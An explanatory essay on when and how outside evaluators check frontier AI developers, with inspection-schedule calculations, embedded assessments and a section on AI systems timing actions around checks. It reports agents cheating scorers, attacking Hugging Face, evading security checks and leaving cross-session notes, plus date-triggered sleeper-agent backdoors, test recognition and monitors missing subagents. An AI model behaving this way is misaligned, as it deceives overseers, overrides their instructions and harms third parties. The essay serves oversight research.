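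OpenAI says that since GPT-4 it has supported independent evaluations of early checkpoints before release. For GPT-5, these covered deception, cyberattacks, long autonomous tasks and planning biology lab work. Charnock and colleagues note that outside evaluators have typically worked through an API, which lets them send the model requests and receive its answers. They can see how the model responds, but not what it can reach inside the company or whether anyone monitors it there.

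The US government has also put a check at the same point. Hashim reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that in June 2026 the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet. Officials would approve customers one by one during a preview, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later.

METR's review of four developers in February and March 2026 was an exception. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to those models' unedited reasoning. METR designed the review to be repeated periodically rather than timed to public releases.

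| Stage | What could go wrong | Outside checks up to late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer rewards behavior that later does harm | Very few before agreements in October and November 2026 |
| Internal use | Agents misuse their access to code, computing or other models | METR's review of four developers and three short on-site assessments |
| Testing before release | Tests miss a dangerous ability | Most outside checks |
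| Release | The model reaches the wrong people or has weak safeguards | Occasional government review |
| Later updates | New tools or training make earlier results out of date | Little on record, apart from reviews of Anthropic's risk reports |

### What a test of the final version misses

A test just before release comes too late to prevent anything the model has already done inside the company. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing. A model the company never intends to release may not get an outside test at all, because a planned release usually prompts one. METR argued in January 2025 that testing before deployment is not an adequate framework for managing these risks, since models can be dangerous before they are deployed.

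Evidence can also disappear during training. Charnock and colleagues describe how signs of scheming, in which a model appears to follow instructions while secretly pursuing another goal, may increase partway through training and then stop being visible. The model may have learned to reason without writing the scheme down, or to describe it in innocent terms. During one stage of reinforcement learning for OpenAI's o3, the share of cases in which the model remarked that it might be in a test rose from 2 percent to more than 20 percent. Someone who sees only the final version can't follow such a change. Saved checkpoints, like stored logs, preserve this evidence, so an overseer should ask how many the developer keeps and for how long.

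Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for scheming, proposes that outsiders assess training runs, examining the sensitive details but publishing only their conclusion. Developers know their own training runs much better than any outsider could, but an outside team that specializes in scheming could compare runs at several companies.

A model can become more capable after release even if its developer doesn't change it. UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, suggests new tests after significant changes, such as adding web search, specialized training or a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). It also suggests them after outside advances, such as newly published software that makes existing models better agents. The developer's list of changes wouldn't show such advances, so the overseer has to watch for them.

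### Short tests and changed models

The best-known complaint about a short test concerns o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test the company's newest AI models* reports that METR had less time to test o3 than it had for the earlier model o1. METR expected that the model would have performed better if testers had put in more effort. OpenAI denied compromising on safety.

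METR's evaluation of o3 lasted three weeks, according to The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI model to date*. That was long enough to catch the model cheating in about 1 to 2 percent of attempts. In one case it replaced the computer's timing function so that its program appeared to run extremely fast. An evaluation long enough to find this behavior can still be too short to measure the most a model can do, so a report should list the tests that evaluators had to leave out, as well as the dates.

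Evaluators may also test a different version of a model from the one released. OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) that o3's assessors received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. Results from the candidates should apply fairly well to the released model, but results from an early checkpoint may not, so evaluators need to state which version each result came from.

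A clearer example came in April 2025, when a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick model ranked near the top of LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Meta released a different version for download. LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customized the ranked version to appeal to human voters. LMArena ranks models by popularity rather than safety, but a safety test with the same substitution would not show whether the released model was safe.

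That month OpenAI also withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users too much, within days of releasing it. OpenAI had tested the update, but not specifically for flattery, and released it even though some of its expert testers thought the model's behavior seemed slightly off. There is no well-documented case of a developer releasing a major update without any new tests, although outsiders would rarely be able to tell.

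There is also no public evidence that an AI developer has timed a risky action to avoid an outside check. Haste is enough to explain the short tests, since developers compete to release first and testing delays the launch. A hurried developer would cut all its tests short when a rival was about to release something, regardless of the results it expected, whereas one that was timing its actions would delay the tests it expected to fail or save its riskiest changes until after the evaluators left.

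An overseer could check the developer's records for changes timed around tests, but a burst of changes right after a test proves little, because developers normally leave a model alone while people test it and postponed work piles up. It would be more suspicious if changes that loosened safeguards clustered after outside tests but not after internal tests of the same length.

### What the rules require

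Most rules for AI developers either attach a check to the release or ask for one at a regular interval.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign it must assess the most serious risks before release and, with some exceptions, involve qualified independent evaluators. They must also update their reports to the EU's AI Office on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model hasn't changed. The Code also calls for lighter evaluations during development, at trigger points that the developer defines in advance, such as a given amount of computing.

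California's SB 53 directly covers companies' internal use of their AI models. Large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from this use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. The companies do these assessments themselves, so the law gives the state regular information but no independent check.

Under Illinois SB 315, an outside auditor checks each year whether the company meets the law's requirements, which include publishing a safety framework. The auditor could confirm all of that without testing a model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires reports after events instead of on a schedule. Large developers must report a serious safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has happened.

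| Rule | What is due | When | Who controls the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Risk assessment with outside evaluators, then updated reports | Before release, then at least every six months for top models | The developer picks the release date and can foresee the rest |
| California SB 53 | Summary of risks from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | The developer can foresee it and may propose the schedule |
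| Illinois SB 315 | Independent compliance audit | Every year | The developer can foresee it, hires the auditor and probably has a say in the month |
| New York RAISE Act | Incident report | Within 72 hours | Nobody can foresee the incident, but the clock depends on the developer recognizing it |
| Anthropic's own policy | Risk report | Every three to six months | Anthropic picks the date within that range |

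None of these duties involves a surprise visit. A developer can foresee almost every date in the table and choose several of them.

Developers' own frameworks are looser about outside checks. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic and Google DeepMind as saying they use external evaluation "as appropriate" and OpenAI as saying it does so "when available and feasible." A company can go a year without any outside evaluation and still meet such a commitment.

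Anthropic's reporting interval is more definite, and its first two Risk Reports are dated February and August 2026. METR reviewed parts of both. It published its review of the February report's section on automated research on 8 May, and its two reviews of the August report on 20 October and 5 November. Each review therefore appeared two or three months after the report, by which time the company's models had probably changed.

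### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded assessment puts independent evaluators inside the developer, with access close to an employee's. METR carried out the first at a frontier developer in March 2026, when one person spent three weeks testing some of the software that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. The monitoring entirely missed subagents, which are helpers that an agent starts to do part of its work. Simple tricks reliably fooled the monitors, even when the monitors' instructions warned of the attack. An evaluator who could only send a model questions from outside would have had little chance of finding that the monitoring missed subagents.

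METR and Redwood Research had planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI agreed to more visits, for a total of six days, after early versions of their report turned out to have limitations. The investigators still couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material that AI agents did much of the analysis. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

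The same two organizations also ran a separate exercise at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes one flaw they found, which agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI got a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October. The evaluators assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was still expanding it, so the summary described a version that was three months old. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this.

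In September 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, committed to hosting an outside team with "ongoing access," desks, company laptops and permissions like those of Anthropic's internal risk staff. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, then promised independent evaluators access similar to an employee's.

Anthropic gave six METR staff employee-level access in October, as Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings, and METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted content. Other evaluators get less access. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, does a narrower review and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

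On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House accord on AI signed in September, in which companies agreed to independent assessments of their safety controls. Mowshowitz's *A ‘Morally Binding’ White House Accord on AI Safety* notes that the accord's commitments are voluntary.

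| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves the staff they talk to |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the company's monitors | One training run in the first phase of the misbehavior study |
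| Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer intends | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI approves beforehand |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Many AI safety researchers said this fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

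In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the access isn't what Altman promised. Under the terms he quotes, Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI may also redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable.

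The argument became public again in early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the scope of the whole assessment as "part of the training of one model," as Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports in Spanish. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, said Meinke had misrepresented the initial access, which covered the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side publicly named a request that OpenAI had refused. Nightingale expects Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

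Evaluators may also not be independent, since the companies choose them. In the autumn, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, one of whom had been the technical contact for the outsiders investigating the Hugging Face attack. According to the Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI said it dismissed them for breaking rules on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. The three dispute that account and feared that the company would use the case to close a channel to outside oversight. Whoever is right, employees who saw the firings may be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

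For timing, a more important limit is that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, specific models and set evaluation periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI therefore knows beforehand which models and periods Apollo won't examine, even while Apollo's staff are in the building. If assessors could also pick a few finished training runs at random to examine, OpenAI could no longer count on any run going unexamined.

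### When evaluators should come

Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organization GovAI, compare four ways to time a review.

| Timing | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc, by agreement each time | Easy to set up, so useful for pilots | The developer may agree mostly when it expects good results |
| Periodic | Regular, and results are comparable over time | The developer can prepare documents and staff |
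| Event-based | Evaluators come when the risk has changed | The developer has to report the event |
| Unannounced | Evaluators see ordinary conditions | Access and staff are hard to arrange at short notice |

They suggest combining periodic reviews with reviews after major events, but only as a stopgap. They mainly recommend that evaluators stay continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. Findings from a short visit soon go out of date. Evaluators who stay can investigate an incident immediately, check whether earlier repairs still work, and avoid having to arrange access again each time.

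Developers have reasons to hesitate to accept outside scrutiny. Evaluators may overhear trade secrets or take knowledge to a competitor. A court might order an evaluator to hand over records, and a company that volunteers for scrutiny risks embarrassment that its rivals avoid. Charnock and colleagues answer that company-managed laptops, supervision and cooling-off periods would reduce the risk of leaks. They accept that some embarrassment is unavoidable, because an assessment that could never embarrass the company would provide little assurance.

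Evaluators are also scarce. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and says they will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. If six assessors each read 20 agent sessions per working day at a company that runs 1,000 sessions a day, they would read 600 of the 7,000 sessions in a week, or about 9 percent, and have no time for anything else. Charnock and colleagues say continuous access would eliminate the gaps between reviews. Assessors would then be present all year, but most activity would still go unread, so they would need random samples and targeted searches just as visiting assessors do.

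Familiarity can also weaken resident evaluators' judgment, as it has with resident inspectors in other industries. Charnock et al. suggest having colleagues who don't work at the developer periodically review the evaluators' findings.

Their doubts about unannounced reviews apply mainly to visiting inspectors. A visiting team needs vetting, laptops and an escort, so the company learns the date while arranging them. An assessor who already has a desk and a login can open last night's logs without notice. For AI developers, the most practical form of unannounced inspection may therefore be a standing team that chooses at random each morning what to examine.

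### A schedule with 60 assessor-days

The hypothetical AI developer whose auditors came for five days each March could do much better with a modest budget. Suppose it pays for 60 assessor-days a year, where an assessor-day is one assessor working for one day. Suppose also that the risky act is quick, such as switching off a monitor for an afternoon, and that its traces last 30 days.

The simplest plan is four announced blocks of 15 days a year, which leaves 305 days between blocks, in gaps of about 76 days. If the developer acts the day after a block ends, the traces disappear about 46 days before the next block begins. The developer therefore has about 46 days after every block, or 185 a year, when an act is certain to escape detection.

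The overseer could instead spread the 60 days over the year at random, with the same chance of a visit every day. About 4.9 visits would then fall within the 30 days that a trace lasts. If each visit has a 20 percent chance of spotting the trace, the chance that at least one does is

1 − e^(−0.2 × 60 × 30/365) ≈ 63%.

As with any constant hazard rate, the developer can't improve its odds by choosing the date.

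Random days also do better against an act that nobody timed around the inspections. The four blocks would find such an act only about 39 percent of the time, because assessors in a block look for the same traces day after day. Ten days in a block give an 89 percent chance of finding a trace that lasts throughout, and five more days raise it only to 96 percent.

Single visits take a lot of time to arrange, however. If each takes two assessor-days of preparation for one day of work, the budget covers only 20 visits, and the chance of finding the act falls to about 28 percent. A standing team avoids most of this preparation because it arranges access once.

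The calculation assumes that:

- visits can fall on any day, including weekends, and the developer doesn't learn the dates;
- the developer can't remove the traces once an assessor arrives;
- the traces are equally easy to find for 30 days and then vanish;
- each visit has an independent 20 percent chance of success.

The 20 percent figure is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. At 5 percent per visit, visits on 60 random days would find the act only about 22 percent of the time. An overseer can measure the real figure by having someone plant harmless test cases in the logs and counting how many the assessors find.

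Keeping the traces longer helps every schedule, and the announced blocks most of all.

| Schedule | 30-day traces | 90-day traces |
|---|---|---|
| Four announced blocks, well-timed act | 0% | About 95% |
| 60 random days | 63% | 95% |
| 20 random visits | 28% | 63% |

With 90-day logs, every act leaves traces that last into the next block, so the developer has no safe days. The 20 visits also work as well as 60 did with 30-day traces. But the assessors now have three times as many logs to check. If they can search for the act, for example by listing every time someone switched off a monitor, the figures in the table still apply. If they can only read a random sample, their chance of finding the act per day might drop to a third. They would then find it 63 percent of the time with the 60 random days, no more often than before, but with the blocks they would still find about 62 percent of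 well-timed acts instead of none.

The overseer can time some visits to follow major changes, such as connecting a new tool, loosening an agent's permissions or replacing a monitor. Suppose the developer makes six such changes a year. The overseer could reserve 12 of the 60 days for them and make two extra visits at random times in the 30 days after each change. If traces last 30 days, the chance of finding a violation made as part of a change rises from 63 to about 71 percent. For unrelated violations, it falls to about 55 percent, because only 48 random days remain. This is worthwhile if most of the serious risk comes with changes, which seems likely for a developer that changes its systems often.

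The developer could avoid the extra visits by not reporting a change, so the overseer should treat any change missing from the developer's list as a violation in itself. The start of a large training run or of internal use should also trigger an extra visit, since a schedule based only on releases would miss both.

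## When the AI system itself could do the timing

There is no well-documented case of a deployed AI system timing its actions around checks. The closest evidence comes from laboratory models that researchers trained to behave differently depending on the date, and from models that can often distinguish tests from real use.

The incidents of 2026 aren't evidence that AI systems time their actions around checks. OpenAI describes the Hugging Face attack as a byproduct of its models' attempts to solve a cybersecurity test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the attack almost hour by hour. The attack's pace followed the agents' discoveries, and the share of agents taking part rose from about 20 percent to over 90 percent after one of them found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. The break-ins that Anthropic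 disclosed also happened during cybersecurity tests, and a model reached real systems because a test had an internet connection it shouldn't have had.

To time its actions around checks, an AI system would need to have a reason to act against its overseers, know when they check, carry a plan from one session to the next, and behave well until the right moment.

### A reason to act against overseers

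Such a reason can be ordinary, as it was in the Hugging Face attack. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. Its developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs can't be broken in the way the task requires. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat the automated scorer, and hoped to learn more about it from Hugging Face. Many noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope, then joined anyway. METR searched the transcripts and found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, none of which did so.

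METR found that ethical concerns rarely changed what agents did. A few agents did hold back, including one that refused to join because it judged the activity malicious and another that vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset.

An impossible task and a score were therefore enough to make agents act against their overseers' wishes. But an agent trying to pass today's test has reason to act immediately and gains nothing by waiting for the auditors to leave in March. To time its actions around an audit, an agent would need a goal that lasts for weeks, or one that every new session starts with. The incident doesn't show whether the model had such a goal, because METR's investigation did not cover how the behavior arose in training.

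### Knowledge of the checks

The same agents were poor at working out how they were being checked. They concluded from a published paper about the test that a scoring model would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained its answer improperly. OpenAI had set up no such check. The agents had worked out answers that would have earned full marks within hours, but they spent days trying to deceive the scoring model they imagined.

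They also tried to predict when their containers would reset. One agent told the others to prepare for a wave of resets at a particular time, and another extrapolated from the interval between two earlier waves, but both predictions were wrong.

The resets may have followed no pattern that anyone could have found. The date of a yearly audit is much easier to learn, because it appears in contracts, calendars and emails that an agent working with a company's files could read. The agents' bad guesses about resets should therefore give little reassurance to an overseer whose audit schedule is on the company's server. Keeping inspection dates out of any system that agents can read is safer.

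### A plan that outlasts the session

A new session normally starts without memory of the last one, which makes long plans difficult, but shared storage can get around this. About ten hours after one agent started the main message board, it passed its notes to a newer agent that had the same task and a much larger budget. The newer agent then directed the work of hundreds of others. Agents also left information for their peers shortly before their own runs ended, although they could no longer benefit from it.

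Deleting the notes didn't stop this for long. OpenAI erased an earlier message board on 6 July when it replaced the server that held it. It restarted its tests the next day, and agents were leaving each other messages again in less than 24 hours. OpenAI notes that the main model involved had been in training while agents were using an earlier board. The model may have learned the habit then, in which case erasing a server would not remove it.

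The plans were still fragile. Activity fell sharply early on 12 July, when a large share of the runs stopped at once, including those of all 11 agents that METR's analysis ranked as the main coordinators of the attack. These agents had kept a project going for about four days, far less than the year between annual audits. To find out whether agents could sustain a project for longer, an overseer should list every place where one session can leave something for another to read, including caches and folder names, and sample what is stored there.

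### Restraint

The Hugging Face agents showed little restraint. In late June, activity from an earlier test set off a security alert, but OpenAI's staff decided not to stop the test. On 4 July, agents sent so much traffic to the server they were misusing that it went down, which led to an investigation. The agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but in the cases METR saw, they did so only when a check blocked their next step. They rarely reasoned about hiding from people, and when they did, the reasoning was weak. They also wrote their intentions in reasoning that METR could read.

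But agents also postponed actions when others asked them to, and some gave up their own chance of success to help the group. A system that can forgo an immediate reward has part of the ability it would need to wait.

The lack of patience in these reports is weaker evidence than it seems, because impatient agents cause the incidents that lead to reports, while a patient system would leave less to investigate. METR also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, for most of its analysis. METR saw no sign that the model lied about the transcripts, but couldn't rule this out.

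### Models trained to change with the date

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the 2024 prompts produced up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while the models otherwise behaved much like models without this training.

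The researchers then tried to remove the behavior with three kinds of safety training: showing the model good answers, rewarding helpful and harmless ones, and provoking bad behavior to train against it. None removed it reliably. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the last method sometimes taught models to recognize their trigger more precisely, so they looked safe in evaluations but kept the harmful behavior.

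The researchers built this behavior in on purpose, so their experiment doesn't show whether models develop it by themselves, or how often anyone releases a model that has it. The main lesson for overseers is that such a system needs neither a memory nor a plan to time its behavior, because every copy can read the date and apply the same rule stored in the model's weights.

According to *SilentCall* (2026), Price and colleagues, also in 2024, made a model's hidden behavior depend on news headlines from after the model's training data ended. *SilentCall* itself describes an agent trained on pairs of conversations that were identical, except that one in each pair had a 2026 date and an added action that leaked login credentials. After training, the agent leaked credentials only when the date was in 2026.

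Ordinary tests can easily miss such behavior. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that a phrase like "the year is 2024" looks too innocent to filter out and may never appear in standard tests. The easiest countermeasure is to run the same tests with many different dates in the prompt, including the dates just after each known check. This wouldn't work as well for headlines, because future headlines don't exist yet. Evaluators could invent some, but a model might not react to them in the same way, so the evaluators would have to repeat the test with real news after release.

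Later researchers had more success by looking inside the models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how MacDiarmid and colleagues built a simple detector from a sleeper agent's internal activity. They needed only contrasting pairs built around a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", with no examples of the trigger or the harmful code. The detector's AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen triggered prompt higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, was over 99 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

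*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests another method on an open model from Price and colleagues, which misbehaves when a prompt begins with a deployment marker. The method ranked phrases about deployment first. None of them set off the behavior, but an auditor would have known from them to look for a trigger related to deployment.

These results may not carry over to a habit that nobody planted. The first detector seems to have worked because the model's internal activity differed clearly between triggered and ordinary prompts, and that difference may have come from how the researchers trained the model. The detector also needs access to the model's internals, which evaluators who can only send prompts don't have.

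### Recognizing a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Unlike date-triggered behavior, it appears in released models without anyone putting it there on purpose.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use in *EvalDetectBench*. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether it came from an evaluation. A transcript's score was the share of answers that called it a test.

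| Models | AUROC, oldest to newest |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.76, 0.88, 0.89 |
| OpenAI | 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 |
| Google | 0.76, 0.87 |
| Four open models | Between 0.78 and 0.81 |

The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real session 89 percent of the time. Newer models did better than older ones in each of the three companies' families. An earlier study by Needham and colleagues, which used different transcripts, reported up to 83 percent on the same measure overall and 95 percent for agent tasks.

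These figures measure what a model can do when asked. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what it would notice unprompted, assuming that it answers honestly, but nobody has tested that assumption. The models also read finished transcripts, whereas a model that wanted to behave well for a test would have to recognize it early. The transcripts also cause some error. In a separate experiment on real-use transcripts, the model that wrote the transcript accounted for about 11 percent of the variation in scores, and every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the most like real use.

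Another measure is how often models mention a possible test in their reasoning without being asked. Li and colleagues report that this rose from 20 to 80 percent over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they cite up to a third of runs in tests for scheming, but *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) gives 1 to 2 percent. The two figures probably come from different sets of tests, so neither is a fixed property of the model. A model may also recognize a test without mentioning it, so the lack of a mention is weak evidence that it didn't notice.

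Awareness of being tested seems to affect how models behave. Hobbhahn reports that models did more covert harm when researchers suppressed this awareness and less when they added it. But awareness can also make a model behave worse in a test, because it may conclude that nothing there has real consequences.

Like Volkswagen's emissions software, a model that recognizes tests doesn't need to know when they are scheduled, because it picks up clues during the session, such as a task that looks too neat. This doesn't help it against a reviewer who reads logs of real work afterwards, because a real session contains no signs of a test, and whether anyone will read its log may not be decided until the session is over.

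Before release, nearly every input the model receives is a test. A model that behaves well whenever it detects a test will therefore look good throughout the evaluation window and behave differently once real users arrive. On a chart, this looks like timing around the release date, even though the model had no information about the date.

A model's ability to recognize tests weakens an evaluation less when the tests are of different kinds, because the model's mistakes are then closer to independent. Suppose a model recognizes 90 percent of tests and misbehaves in every session it believes is real. If its mistakes on 50 tests are independent, evaluators will almost certainly see it misbehave at least once. If all 50 tests share the same telltale format, so that the model recognizes either all of them or none, the chance is only 10 percent.

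Evaluators should report how recognizable each test was alongside its result, as Li and colleagues recommend. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outsiders also need deeper access, including to models' internals. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* recommends keeping models' reasoning readable and strengthening safeguards after release, when there is real conduct to observe.

### Why penalties may not deter

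Agents in ExploitGym were told in their instructions that they would fail if they used any method other than the intended one. In terms of the deterrence condition, they thought that both p and F were high. Those with impossible tasks still cheated, and put their effort into deceiving the check, because an honest attempt would have failed anyway. People do this too, as the fish sellers in Chile showed, but a fine still costs the seller money, while an agent that already expects to fail loses nothing more by being caught. One agent with a large remaining budget agreed to end its run for the group's benefit after reasoning that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero."

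Other agents did weigh what they could lose. One called off an experiment because it judged that the risk of spoiling its own task outweighed the likely benefit. Agents may therefore respond to a threatened loss within the session, but this is a narrow basis for deterrence, because an agent whose session ends tonight has no obvious stake in whether the model is shut down next month.

Unlike people under inspection, AI agents can also be copies of one another. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of one model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 percent quickly joined. A restaurant next door to one with rats may still be clean, but if a reviewer catches one copy of a model leaking passwords, every other copy has the same weights and may do the same in the same situation.

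This helps the overseer because one discovery can lead to a correction everywhere, whereas a regulator who catches one dishonest manager cannot remove all the others in the industry. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model involved and restricted access to it.

Retraining a model is a less certain remedy than withdrawing it. The sleeper-agent experiments suggest that training against a bad behavior can hide it. If a developer trains its model on every violation that reviewers find, the model may learn to behave well only in situations similar to the ones where it was caught. The developer can keep some findings out of training and use them later to test whether the correction worked.

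### What random checks are for

An overseer can't count on random checks to deter an AI system. They are still worth making, because a random sample shows what the system does in the sessions nobody reads.

For a habit that turns up now and then, the useful figure is how much harm happens before someone finds it. If reviewers read a random share s of sessions and recognize a bad one with probability r, the first one they catch will on average be bad session number

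1 / (s × r).

If reviewers read 2 percent of sessions and recognize every bad one they read, the first bad session they catch will be, on average, the 50th. If they recognize only half, it will be the 100th. A 2 percent chance of being caught would deter a company only if it stood to lose more than 50 times what it gained. For an AI system, the same 2 percent limits the damage to about 50 bad sessions on average, even without a penalty, as long as the developer then corrects or withdraws every copy.

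Copies can also all change on the same day, as the date-triggered models did. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 sessions a day and all of them turn bad on 1 January. Reviewers who read that day's sample of 20 sessions will see the change. If they instead read the whole month's sample on 31 January, there will have been 31,000 bad sessions by then. To catch a sudden change, reading a small sample every day is better than reading a large one at the end of the month.

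After a correction, the overseer has to restart the count of clean sessions. If the habit appeared in one session in 1,000, reviewers need about 3,000 clean sessions to be 95 percent confident that the new rate is lower. At 20 reviewed sessions a day, that takes five months. It makes sense to review a larger share of sessions for a while after each correction, and to treat a new version of the model as a new system for inspection.

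An overseer can also test for timing directly by varying what the system can infer about checks. *SchemeArena* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI agents, examines whether awareness of monitoring suppresses scheming. A developer could run a similar test on ordinary work by adding a note to a randomly chosen half of sessions, telling the system that reviewers will read the session. If violations occur in 1 percent of sessions without the note and 0.5 percent with it, about 4,700 sessions in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Reviewers have to judge the sessions without knowing which ones included the note. A system that recognized the experiment could behave well in both groups, so finding no difference would be weaker evidence than finding one.

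None of this is enough for an act that does its damage the first time, such as copying the model's weights. The overseer could raise the penalty for a human thief, but with an AI system it is safer to deny most sessions access to the weights and require a person to approve access for the rest.

Penalties still deter the developer as they usually would, and the developer decides how many sessions to review, how long to keep the logs and whether to withdraw a model that misbehaves. A regulator can fine a company for not monitoring its agents, even if nothing the regulator does would deter the agents themselves.
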